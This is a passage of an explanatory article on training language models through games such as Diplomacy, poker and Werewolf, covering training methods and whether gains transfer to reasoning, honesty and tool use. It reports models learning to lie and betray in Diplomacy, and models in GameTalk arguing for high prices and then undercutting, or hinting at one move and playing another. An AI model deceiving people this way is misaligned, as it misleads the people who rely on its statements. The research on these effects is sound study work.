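# Game-based training of language models for honesty, tool use and helpfulness

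## What does it mean to train a language model on games?

In game-based training, developers improve a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by having it play games and adjusting it based on how well it does. The model reads a description of the position, writes a move and reads what happened next, while a separate program applies the rules and calculates the score. Developers already train models on written text and on human ratings of their answers. Games add practice that people don't have to rate, because the rules determine how well the model did.

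*We Trained an AI on a Board Game* (Duffy, 2026) describes how Duffy's company, Good Start Labs, trained Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba Cloud, on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances set around the First World War. Duffy reports that the model improved by over 10 percent on other games. It also did better on Tau2, which tests how models handle customer-support conversations, and on IBM's AssetOpsBench, which tests industrial maintenance work. He thinks this is because Diplomacy and customer support require the same habits, such as keeping track of context while priorities shift. His earlier article, *AI Ran Out of Internet. Now It’s Learning by Playing Games Again*, listed lying less and handling many tools better among the things developers might want from games. Duffy has a stake in the answer because his company's business is games for AI. Experiments are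 needed to determine whether playing games makes a model more honest, more helpful or better with tools, and a few definitions will make those experiments easier to understand.

### The parts of a training run

The game environment is the program that holds the rules, shows the model the state of play, accepts its moves and computes the score. An episode is one play of the game from start to end. The policy is the model, seen as a rule that turns what it observes into a choice of action. The reward is the number that training is designed to increase, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

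Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, put this formally. At step *t* the world is in a state *sₜ*. The model receives an observation of it, often a partial one (a poker player sees only her own cards), and chooses an action *aₜ*, after which the environment moves to a new state. Training searches for the settings θ of the model that make the expected total reward as large as possible:

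J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

E is an average over the episodes the policy would produce, R is the reward at a step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary training on human preferences is the special case with a single step, in which the model answers a prompt and the answer gets a score. A game has many steps and often gives a reward only at the end, so training has to determine which moves contributed to it.

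Zhang and colleagues also divide what a model writes into text, which leaves the world unchanged, and actions, which fetch information or change something. Moving north in a maze and querying a search engine are both actions, which is the formal reason to hope that training on games might help with tool use. The division is less clear in negotiation games, where a message changes what the other players do next.

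When developers train a language model on a game, they choose which behaviors to reward. *Diplomacy RL*, a model card from Good Start Labs, describes one such training run. Its reward formula adds points for territory and for messages sent, and subtracts a little for a malformed command, but has no term for whether the messages were true.

Developers can train a language model on games in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates recorded games, usually only the ones that went well. In reinforcement learning, the model plays and receives a reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Imitation is simple and stable, but it depends on good examples and never tests what would happen if the model acted differently. Reinforcement learning needs only a reward, but it is open to reward hacking, where the model increases the reward in a way its designers did not intend.

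### What different games reward

The scoring of a game matters more than its theme for what a player can learn from it.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, and gave a reward only at the end. Each game was chosen for a skill: tic-tac-toe for spatial reasoning, Kuhn poker for probability, and a trading game, Simple Negotiation, for strategy. Kuhn poker is a version of poker with two players and three cards. A player who holds the jack and faces a bet can work out that folding loses one chip and calling loses two, since the jack is the lowest card. Practice at such calculations could plausibly help with mathematics, though the game also rewards an occasional bluff with the jack. Matching games to skills is partly guesswork. *SPIRAL* reports that the model trained on poker won 91.7 percent of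 its games of Pig Dice, a game of chance, against models trained on the other two games. But against an outside opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, all three specialists and an off-the-shelf chat model won more than 97 percent of their Pig Dice games, so that result is little evidence about the effect of poker in particular.

Mixed-motive games give players some interests in common and some opposed. Most real negotiations are like this, because both sides prefer a deal to none but disagree about its terms. Simple Negotiation counts as zero-sum only because Liu and colleagues scored it with a winner and a loser. In Diplomacy, the standard example of a mixed-motive game, seven players compete for supply centres on a map. Each turn they talk in private pairs, where no promise is binding, and then all submit orders at the same moment. Allies matter because one player's unit may support another's.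 A model could learn from this to read intentions and build trust, or to break trust when that gives it an advantage. Duffy wrote up a Diplomacy contest between leading models in June 2025. According to the article's subtitle on Every's *Alex Duffy* page, the most successful models had learned to lie and betray.

Fully cooperative games give everyone the same score. In the card game Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so that each sees every hand except their own, and together they try to build five coloured stacks in order, for at most 25 points. A player may spend one of eight shared tokens to tell a teammate which of their cards are red, or which are threes. There are too few tokens to say everything, so good players also consider why a teammate chose a particular hint, which is usually that the card can be played now. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi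 Challenge*, proposed the game as a test of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. They also found that agents that learned Hanabi by playing with copies of themselves became unreliable with unfamiliar partners. These agents were not language models, but the weakness bears on helpfulness because every new user is an unfamiliar partner for a deployed assistant.

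In social deduction games such as Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us, some players have hidden roles and the others try to identify them. A model that plays both sides practices lying and detecting lies, and could get better at both.

Dialogue games are defined by their medium and can use different kinds of reward. Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025), in *An Environment for Exploring Learning Through Conversational Interaction*, use the term for rule-governed activities with a goal that players pursue mainly by talking. In Taboo, for example, one player describes a word without using it or a list of related words, and the other guesses. A program called the Game Master passes messages between the players and stops play when someone breaks the format. Such games could plausibly teach a model to describe things clearly, ask useful questions and follow instructions.

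### From backgammon to general skills

Researchers used games for machine learning long before language models existed. In the early 1990s, TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself. Tesauro reports in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* that it reached a strong intermediate level when its input was only the raw board position, and a strong master level once he added hand-made features. According to *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon*, board games suited machine learning because they are hard to play well but easy to simulate and score. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, but like TD-Gammon, it could do nothing except play its own game.

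Cicero, which a team at Meta presented in 2022, combined a language model with a planning module to play Diplomacy. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that it entered 40 games of an anonymous online league, scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than once. The planning module predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own, while the language model, trained on messages from some 40,000 human games, wrote its messages. Self-play can in principle find an unbeatable policy in a finite two-player zero-sum game, but where players need allies it may lead to behaviour that humans find alien. The team therefore could not rely on self-play alone, and the training penalised the planner for straying too far from human behaviour.

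Cicero's limited honesty came from the way its designers connected the two modules, not from the reward for winning. It wrote each message from an "intent", the moves it currently planned for itself and expected of its correspondent. Experts checked unfiltered messages from 126 situations and judged 93 percent consistent with the plan, against 76 percent for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board. But Cicero recomputed its plan after every message it sent or received, so a sincere offer could lapse minutes later.

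Cicero's developers wanted a strong Diplomacy player. Liu and colleagues distinguish their own work by its goal. They use competition to develop reasoning that should be useful outside the games, and winning at tic-tac-toe matters little to them.

### Three traits that are easy to mistake for something else

Honesty means saying what one believes and not trying to create false beliefs, while accuracy means having correct beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model intends the hearer to accept. It treats the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie as the model's belief. One item concerns the 2020 poverty rate in the United States, which was 11.4 percent. A model that gives that figure in answer to a neutral question but writes "under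 5 percent" in a press release for a client who would like it lower is accurate but dishonest, while a model that believes the rate is 9 percent and writes 9 percent both times is mistaken but honest. Across 27 models, all from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

The test excluded role-play and plainly fictional settings because a falsehood there may not be real deceit. This restriction is awkward for games, but I think it is right to respect it. A bluff at poker wrongs nobody who agreed to play, so a count of false statements inside a game cannot by itself measure honesty outside it.

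Deception includes more than lying, since an agent can create a false belief with a true statement or a move in a game. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* formally defines deception for learning agents as acting to cause a false belief in someone else in order to gain by it. The definition uses structural causal games, which model how each player's choices affect the other players and the outcome. The finesse, a move in Hanabi, is a borderline case in which a brief false belief helps the whole team score. One player gives a truthful hint that leads a teammate to mistake a card for a playable one. A second teammate foresees the mistake, infers that they hold the card that would make the play succeed, and plays it first.

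Helpfulness means serving the user's needs, even when that requires disagreeing with them. Agreeableness is a cooperative and accommodating manner, and it becomes sycophancy when the model tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. For example, a traveller might ask a support agent to move a flight when the fare rules forbid changes. An agreeable agent sympathises and promises to sort it out, while a helpful one refuses the change and looks for something the rules do permit, such as a credit towards a later flight. A tester who asks only how pleasant the conversation was will wrongly prefer the agreeable agent.

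A model can also play a game well but use tools badly, or the reverse. A tool call is a structured request by which a model runs an outside function, such as a search, a database query or a game order. A model may find the best chess move but submit it in a form the program rejects, or it may send correctly formed commands and still lose the game. A tester can assess the two skills separately by asking for moves from the same positions, once in plain words and once through the function. The tester can then give the model a set of functions it has not seen before. Only success with these would suggest that its skill with tools transfers to new ones.

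### The ladder of transfer

Transfer is a change in performance or behaviour on tasks that were not part of the training. It comes in degrees, and at each degree a gain can have a less interesting explanation than the one researchers hope for.

| Where the test lies | Example | What else could explain a gain |
|---|---|---|
| New instances of the same game | Fresh words in Wordle | Tactics that fit only this game |
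| Similar games | Training on tic-tac-toe, testing on Snake | A shared format for moves |
| Academic tests | Mathematics problems | Longer or tidier answers |
| Realistic tasks | Customer support with tools | Familiarity with the interface |
| Dispositions such as honesty | Pressure to misstate a known fact | Greater knowledge |

Horst and colleagues measured several of these at once on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on seven dialogue games and scored it out of 100 on new instances of those games and on seven games it had not seen. Their best version of supervised fine-tuning gained more on the trained games, 20.7 points against 5.5 for reinforcement learning with GRPO, a method that scores each episode relative to the average of a group. But supervised fine-tuning lost 2.1 points on the new games and 9.6 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, while GRPO gained 9.3 on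 the new games and left instruction following almost unchanged (−0.2).

Roughly two thirds of the 9.3-point gain came from the model breaking the format less often. The score multiplies the share of episodes in which the model kept to the rules by the quality of its play. That share rose from 55 to 67 percent, while quality rose from 45 to 50. Fewer format errors are useful, but they are a more modest improvement than better strategy.

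Later work distinguishes these levels. *GlyphBench* (2026) tests unseen versions of its training games separately from unseen reasoning problems. *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026) offers a comparison from outside games. One pass of training in a realistic simulation of business work raised GLM 4.6's score by 11.4 points on new tasks in the same simulation, and by 7.4 percent on the retail part of τ²-Bench, the test Duffy calls Tau2. Gains on different tests are not strictly comparable, but training may lose some of its effect even on tasks it closely resembles. Training on a board game may lose more, because it resembles those tasks less.

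The step to dispositions differs in kind from the others. Ren and colleagues distinguish capabilities, what a model can do, from propensities, what it tends to do, and every level up to realistic tasks mostly measures capabilities. A model that has become better at tracking what other people believe can use the skill to explain itself clearly or to mislead them, and a higher score in Snake or algebra is not evidence of which it will tend to do.

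## How is the training done?

Training on games starts from written records of play, which pair what a model saw on each turn with what it wrote in reply. The simplest methods train the model to imitate the good games. More complex methods also use the bad games and estimate how much each game should count. The result also depends on which games the model plays and against whom.

### Copying good play

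Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy good games, which can come from people or from a stronger model. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 331 Werewolf games from 17 experienced players for *Multi-agent KTO*. The players also wrote down the reasoning behind their night actions, speeches and votes. Liu and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, play against itself, then trained smaller models to imitate 25,000 of its winning games.

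For each recorded turn, training reduces the loss

L(θ) = −log π(c\*, a\* | s)

Here s is what the player saw, c\* is the recorded reasoning and a\* is the recorded move. π is the probability that the model, with its current settings θ, would write exactly that reasoning and move, so a lower loss means closer imitation.

The teacher's recorded reasoning is essential. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on two versions of the same game records, one with the teacher's reasoning and one with only its moves. After training on the moves alone, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 28.8 percent on 13 reasoning tests, down from 45.5 percent before this training. It had learned to skip the reasoning and began almost every reply with its final answer. Three larger models' scores fell even further, and these models often formatted their answers to test questions as game moves.

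Imitation also copies mistakes. Expert games contain poor decisions, and in a team game like Werewolf a player can vote badly and still win.

Filtered behaviour cloning trains the model on its own best games instead of an outside expert's. The model plays many episodes, a program keeps those with the highest rewards, the model trains on them, and the cycle repeats. *GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) used a version called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) to train a small model on games that involve conversation. The model held several complete conversations in parallel, then trained on all of its turns from the most successful ones.

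Training only on successful games is already a crude form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the games that are kept and 0 for the rest. It wastes information, because the model could have learned what to avoid from the discarded games. It also treats every turn of a kept game as equally good, including any blunders. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues suspect that learning only from successes makes a model settle on the first pattern that works.

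### Learning from better and worse replies

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of replies to the same situation x. One reply, y₁, led to a better result than the other, y₂. The loss for a pair is

L = −log σ( β log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a change from the frozen copy counts. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better reply while halving that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.626.

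Each pair compares two replies to the same situation, but a conversation rarely passes through the same situation twice. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues therefore paused a conversation at one of the model's turns and made eight copies of it. The model wrote a new reply in each copy, and each conversation then ran to its end. Eight replies give up to 28 pairs, and in each pair the preferred reply is the one with the higher final reward.

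Ye and colleagues judged that pairs would be too hard to obtain in Werewolf, where nine players talk and each moment occurs once. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single replies with a label of desirable or unacceptable. After first training their models on the expert games, they labelled individual steps of new games in three ways:

- Rules of thumb covered night actions and votes. A witch who poisons a werewolf has made a desirable move, for example, and villagers who split their votes have not.
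- The other players' votes served as a judgment on speeches, on the assumption that a player whom the others vote out probably spoke badly.
- A separate model, such as GPT-4o, checked whether speeches contradicted themselves or the events of the game.

Labeling each step separately avoids rewarding a bad vote just because the team won. But the labels based on votes measure whether a speaker convinced the others, not whether the speaker told the truth.

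The largest KTO model won 61 percent of its games on average against seven models, including itself, while the same model trained only on expert games won 54.6 percent. In direct matches, the KTO model won 58 of 100 games against the imitation-only model, which could be luck. KTO probably helped, but the model already had most of its skill after imitation.

### Reinforcement learning over many turns

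REINFORCE, a method from 1992, learns from the rewards directly. It changes the model's settings in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) ]

The term ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) is the change that would make reply yₜ more likely in situation sₜ, and R is the final result of the episode. After a win (R = +1), training makes every reply the model wrote in that game more likely, and after a loss (R = −1) it makes them less likely. This wrongly makes blunders in winning games more likely, but blunders appear more often in losses, so the errors average out over many games.

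The averaging takes many games, so the method needs a lot of computation. Li and colleagues report about 360 hours of processor time for sixteen imitation runs and about 9,100 hours for twelve reinforcement learning runs, roughly thirty times as much per run.

Developers can make individual training updates less noisy by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the episode's expected reward, from the reward the model received. The difference is called the advantage. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average direction of training, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the moves the model chose.

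Suppose that in self-play the first mover wins 60 percent of the time and loses the rest, for an average return of 0.20. The second mover then averages −0.20. With a limited number of games, plain REINFORCE tends to make whatever the model writes as first mover more likely and whatever it writes as second mover less likely, regardless of quality. A single baseline for both players wouldn't help, because every win for one is a loss for the other, so their average return is always zero.

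Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate baseline b for each game and each seat, a method they call role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE). After each episode they update the baseline and then calculate the advantage A:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

The training uses an α of 0.95, so each new result moves the baseline 5 percent of the way towards that result. If a first mover with a baseline of 0.20 wins, the baseline becomes 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24, and the advantage is 0.76. If a second mover with a baseline of −0.20 wins, the baseline becomes −0.14 and the advantage is 1.14. The less expected win therefore has more influence on the model. Updating the baseline first makes each advantage 5 percent smaller than it would be with the old baseline, but this makes no important difference.

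Without RAE, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it replied with just a move such as "bet". Liu and colleagues call this thinking collapse, and variously report that it starts at 100, 150 and 200 training steps. The model's average score on mathematics tests fell from 35 to 12 percent around the time its reasoning disappeared. With RAE, the reasoning stayed at roughly 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

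They attribute the collapse to noisy updates that pushed the model towards degenerate answers. The updates did swing erratically and then shrink to almost nothing, which would have left the model little chance of recovering. The comparison is good evidence that separate baselines prevent the collapse, but it doesn't explain why noise would shorten the reasoning in particular.

In the simplest form of GRPO, the baseline is the average return of a group of episodes that start from the same conditions. If a model plays a trading game four times from the same position and earns 7, 5, 5 and 3 points, the average is 5 and the advantages are +2, 0, 0 and −2. Training makes the replies from the best game more likely and those from the worst less likely, while the other two games have no effect. If all four games had earned 5 points, the model would have learned nothing from them.

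The version that Conchello Vendrell and colleagues used also divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the returns are. In this example the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Returns of 5.1, 5, 5 and 4.9 would give the same advantages, so a trivial difference within one group can count as much as a large difference in another.

Comparing replies within a group is fair only if they respond to the same situation, and long games soon diverge. Copying conversations solves this problem for GRPO, as it does for DPO. The model is trained only on the first reply after the copying point, so it gets feedback on one turn instead of a whole game. Judging eight versions of that reply requires playing eight conversations to the end.

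### Rewarding whole conversations

Conchello Vendrell and colleagues compared STaR, GRPO and DPO on three games in which players talk before they act. In rock-paper-scissors, players can use the conversation to learn or influence what the opponent will do. In a price competition, two sellers set prices over several rounds, and the one with the lower price takes the whole market. Both do well if they keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity and a price.

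| Training | Rock-paper-scissors: games won | Price competition: earnings (0.5 = perfect cooperation, 1 = full monopoly profit) | Bargaining power (0.5 = balanced deal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| STaR | 51% | −0.05 | 0.34 |
| GRPO | 73% | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| DPO | 71% | 0.44 | 0.82 |

GRPO and DPO clearly improved play in all three games. STaR helped in rock-paper-scissors but did slightly worse than no training at bargaining, despite the paper's claim that every trained model substantially beat the untrained one. It is less certain whether GRPO or DPO did better. The experiments used only one model, with 3 billion parameters, playing against a fixed copy of itself, and the results have no error bars.

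All three methods also added other terms to the game's own reward. The largest was a bonus for "leverage opportunity", the best average result the model could get given what its opponent was now likely to do. If the model talks its opponent into playing rock almost every time, leverage is high because paper will almost always win. The model still has to choose the right move to get that result.

The leverage bonus, which rewards the model for influencing its opponent, came from a pilot experiment with GRPO in which the trained model played rock-paper-scissors but could not choose paper. The model won 17 percent of games before training and 42 percent after training on the game's result alone. Adding a reward for predicting the opponent accurately improved its predictions, but it won only 21 percent of games. Adding the leverage bonus instead raised its wins to 56 percent, though its predictions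 were less accurate than after training on the game's result alone.

The models often influenced other players dishonestly. In the price competition, the DPO model argued for high prices and then set a lower one to capture the market. In rock-paper-scissors, the best models hinted at one move and played another. A final bonus rewarded natural-sounding dialogue, but the formula, like the Diplomacy reward, did not account for whether the messages were true.

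### Choosing an opponent

Liu and colleagues trained models against three kinds of opponent: a player that moved at random, a fixed language model, and the model itself. Training against the random player collapsed. One plausible reason is that careless play often beats a random opponent, so winning is weak evidence that the model reasoned well.

The model's win rate against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from zero at step 16 to 37.5 percent at step 128 and 62.5 percent at step 384. In self-play, its win rate against its own version from 16 steps earlier barely changed, going from 52.3 to 51.7 and then 50.9 percent.

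A rising win rate against a fixed opponent shows that the model is learning to beat that opponent. It might be getting better in general, or it might have found a weakness it can exploit repeatedly. Liu and colleagues conclude that it was exploitation, but the win rate alone can't establish this. Better evidence is that the models trained against fixed opponents stopped improving and gained less on reasoning tests than the self-play model.

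Self-play should produce a win rate near 50 percent, because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. But a model that had stopped learning would also win half its games against a recent copy of itself, so developers need an outside test to know whether self-play is working.

Self-play keeps the games close, which makes their results informative. If a model loses every game to a much stronger opponent, its baseline falls towards −1 and its advantages shrink towards zero, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Self-play avoids this unless the games end in draws. Li and colleagues repeated self-play on the three games from the earlier study, and draws rose from about 10 percent of episodes to between 25 and 31 percent by the end of training. Good players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so a model can run out of things to learn from a small set of simple games.

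Playing only against itself can also make a model rigid. In Werewolf, the seer can secretly check another player's role each night, and werewolves often pretend to be the seer. Ye and colleagues describe a model that played well when two players claimed to be the seer but much worse when only one or more than three did. They concluded that imitation and self-play did not provide enough variety, so they assigned roles at random to a pool of models that included GPT-4o, Claude and several they had trained themselves.

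### Writing and checking new games

Another way to add variety is to train on more games. Writing games by hand is slow. Li and colleagues had a language model write new ones, starting from the three handwritten games in the earlier self-play study. The main risk is that a mistake in a game's code makes the reward wrong, and the model being trained then learns to play a broken game.

Templates limit the risk. Each template contains fixed code that assigns the reward and shows each player only the information they are allowed to see. The language model can fill in only a few functions, such as those that determine which moves are legal or who has won. The three templates cover games of placing pieces on a grid, betting on cards and trading resources.

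GPT-5 acts as both designer, writing a game's rules in plain language, and engineer, turning them into code. In the betting template, fixed code deals the cards, runs the betting and awards the chips, so the engineer writes little more than the function that ranks hands. One of the resulting games, Modular Sum Showdown, adds up the ranks in a hand, divides by a set number and compares the remainders. When dividing by 5, a hand of 3 and 4 has a remainder of 2, so it loses to a hand of 1 and 2, which has a remainder of 3.

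Most of the checks run two versions of a game from the same random starting point, with the same moves, and compare the results. The results must be identical if the versions differ only in the symbols on the board, and at least one must change if they differ in a rule. To test for leaks, a program swaps the opponent's hidden cards and confirms that what the other player sees doesn't change.

Another check uses simple bots that try to maximise their own scores. It exists because one trading game passed every other replay test even though each possible trade hurt one of the players. These bots never traded, and every game ended in a draw.

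These tests can show that a game runs properly, but not that it matches the designer's description. To check this, Qwen3-32B, a model from another family, writes its own version from the same rules without seeing the engineer's code. If the two versions ever produce different results from the same moves, the game is rejected. A final check removes duplicates of existing games.

Li and colleagues tested the checks by planting errors in the three original games. The checks caught all 30 faulty versions. When the error declared the loser the winner, only the comparison with the second version caught it, because the rest of the game still worked. The comparison can't catch a mistake that both models make, so the researchers also read the code of ten accepted games. Eight matched their rules exactly and two deviated slightly.

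GPT-5 proposed 80 games, of which 75 passed the replay tests and 26 entered the final collection. The published rejection counts account for only a few of the 49 games that passed the tests but were left out. With the three original games and variations in rules, board size and notation, the collection has 336 versions.

### A baseline for rarely played games

A large collection of games is a problem for RAE because its baseline, an estimate of the expected result, becomes accurate only after many plays of the same game. With α at 0.95, a baseline that starts at zero has covered only 23 percent of the distance to the true average after five plays. When each of several hundred versions is played only a few times in training, most baselines are still badly wrong.

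CRAB, the replacement that Li and colleagues propose, combines two estimates of the expected result. One is the average return from the other episodes of the same game and seat in the current batch. The other is a prior, a prediction based on the game's rules, its size and the player's seat, which a simple linear model learns from all earlier batches. The prior is available even for a version the model has never played. The baseline for episode i is

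bᵢ = (K′ȳ + κm) / (K′ + κ)

K′ is the number of other episodes, ȳ is their average return, m is the prior and κ sets the prior's weight. In the main experiments, κ is 4 and the model plays each version five times, so K′ is also 4 and the average and the prior count equally.

For example, suppose the model wins a game, and its four other games from the same seat were three wins and a loss, for an average of 0.5. If the prior is 0.1, the baseline is (4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1) / 8 = 0.3, and the win has an advantage of 0.7. For each move, CRAB then subtracts half of an estimate of how favourable the position already was, on a scale from −1 to 1. If that estimate was 0.4, the advantage falls to 0.5, because winning from a good position is less of an achievement.

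Combining the estimates works because an average of four games is noisy, while the prior is steadier but ignores how particular rules interact. The best value of κ is the variance of a single game's result divided by the average squared error of the prior. Li and colleagues measured the errors by freezing a partly trained model and having it play 1,500 games. The mean squared error was 0.240 for the four-game average, 0.129 for the prior and 0.096 for the combination.

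Better baselines should lead to better training, and all four models tested averaged 0.5 to 2.2 points higher on 13 reasoning tests when trained with CRAB than with RAE on the same games. But CRAB differs from RAE in both the combined baseline and the adjustment for position, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

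## Do reasoning skills learned in games carry over to other tasks?

Training on games raises small models' scores on tests of mathematics and general reasoning, but those scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with games. A model might be copying a stronger model's reasoning, or learning to give its answers in the format the test requires.

SPAG (2024), an early attempt, trained a model on a single word game, Adversarial Taboo. Liu and colleagues note that SPAG's model learned from batches of recorded games, whereas their own models kept playing new games as they improved. Their work and MARSHAL (2026) both used self-play over many turns on a handful of handwritten games. Li and colleagues cite these two newer projects as evidence that game training transfers to general reasoning.

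### Gains from three simple games

Liu and colleagues trained models for 400 steps on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, then gave them eight tests unrelated to games. Six cover mathematics, from school competitions to university problems. The other two are GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects.

The main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model, which means it has learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The table gives average scores on the eight tests and compares self-play with imitating winning games played by the larger Qwen3-32B.

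| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The result for Qwen3-4B-Base is unlikely to be luck. Self-play averaged 44.5 and imitation averaged 39.6 over three runs with different random seeds, and each varied by only about half a point.

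On this model, imitation raised the score by 5.7 points, or 54 percent of the 10.5-point gain from self-play. The share was 65 percent for Qwen3-8B-Base but only 15 percent for Octothinker. A Qwen model can therefore get more than half the benefit of self-play by training on the larger model's games. The percentages compare separate training runs and don't measure how much of the self-play gain came from imitation, because the self-play model never saw those games. Doubling the number of games to about 52,000 left the imitation score at 39.7, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the remaining gap.

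Self-play also prepared the model better for harder versions of the same games: tic-tac-toe on a 5×5 board, poker with five cards and negotiation over eight resources. The imitation model's average win rate fell from 39.1 percent on the original games to 18.4 percent on the harder ones, while the self-play model's fell from 47.1 to 36.1 percent.

The last two models in the table, which developers had already trained to answer questions, gained much less from self-play, only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Another such model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, improved by 2 percent according to the paper, but the average of its eight published scores rose one point, from 74.3 to 75.3. It did slightly worse on three of the eight tests.

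### Which habits carry over?

Liu and colleagues think self-play teaches habits of reasoning that are also useful in mathematics. To look for them, they had GPT-4.1 read 290 poker games and 46,792 solutions to maths problems. It identified three common patterns and then marked where each one appeared. These are the frequencies late in training:

| Pattern | In poker | In mathematics |
|---|---|---|
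| Working through possible cases one at a time | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising a regularity | 35% | 45% |

A poker player who holds the jack can compare folding with calling. Someone solving an equation can work through cases in the same way, trying n = 0, then n = 1, and so on. Expected values are less common in mathematics because most problems don't involve uncertain outcomes. As the model developed these reasoning patterns, its average maths score rose from 31.2 to 39.6.

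However, a habit can be equally common in two subjects without having carried over from one to the other. Many maths problems call for case analysis, so a model trained only on mathematics might use it as often. The researchers had trained such a model for another experiment but didn't include it in their analysis of patterns. The poker sample also focused on games the model won, so it can't show whether these habits helped the model win.

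The labels may be unreliable. GPT-4.1 chose the patterns, counted them and explained why they transferred. In one prompt, the researchers asked it for "the clearest examples of reasoning transfer", which assumes that transfer happened. They checked some labels by hand but gave no error rate.

A labelling model can also mistake layout for reasoning. The paper's main example is a problem that asks for three dates in the history of the universe, rounded to the nearest power of 10. Early in training, the model answered in continuous text. By the end, it divided its answer into "Case 1", "Case 2" and "Case 3". The paper counts this as systematic case analysis with every case solved correctly, but the cases were three separate questions, not alternative possibilities. The trained model also left one answer as 20 minutes and rounded another to 400,000 years, neither of which is a power of 10.

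### Rewarding reasoning that looks transferable

A player can win with a rule of thumb that is useless elsewhere, such as "a king beats a queen", and a reward for winning reinforces it anyway. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to favour more general reasoning. They kept the same three games and had GPT-4 grade the model's reasoning in a sample of them. The grades change each game's advantage A:

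A′ = A · φ + 0.2 · ψ

The first grade, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is. It combines scores for general concepts (weighted 0.35), clear structure (0.35) and appeals to principles (0.30). The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens (weighted 0.35), adapts (0.25) and stays coherent (0.40) over the game.

Suppose a win has an advantage of 0.76. If the reasoning scores 1 for general concepts, 0.5 for structure and 0 for principles, φ is 0.525. If it deepens and stays coherent but doesn't adapt, ψ is 0.75. The new advantage is 0.76 × 0.525 + 0.2 × 0.75, or about 0.55.

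Oddly, the formula can penalize abstract reasoning more than other reasoning when the model loses. If A is −1.14, abstract reasoning with a φ of 1 receives the full penalty, while reasoning with a φ of 0 receives none from that term. So φ makes abstract reasoning count for more whether the model wins or loses, and only ψ directly rewards a way of reasoning.

Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 10 to 20 percent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths exam, and from 3.3 to 13.3 percent on the 2025 exam. Each exam has 30 questions, so the model answered three more correctly on each. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, it gained about 10 points. Removing ψ lowered the 2024 AIME score by 6.7 points, which is only two questions. Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at every AIME question, which gives much steadier scores.

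Human judges also rated the reasoning in 50 games. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the new model 4.06 for abstraction, compared with 3.24 for the model trained by self-play without the grades and 2.48 for the untrained model. The training therefore produced the style of reasoning it rewarded, but it is uncertain how much that style helps with mathematics.

Feng and colleagues also repeated the original self-play training with its published code and reproduced only some of its gains. On AMC-23, another competition test, the retrained model scored 45 percent, below the untrained model's 50, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6. AMC-23 has only 40 questions, so the drop amounts to two answers. The large gain on Minerva Math, which has 272 questions, did reappear, with the retrained model scoring 42.3 percent and the untrained model about 24.

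### Learning how to answer

The main objection to all these results is that a base model can fail a test even when it is able to solve the problems. It may ramble until it reaches the length limit or fail to mark its final answer. Games require a clear move at the end of every reply, so training on them could correct these failures without improving the model's reasoning.

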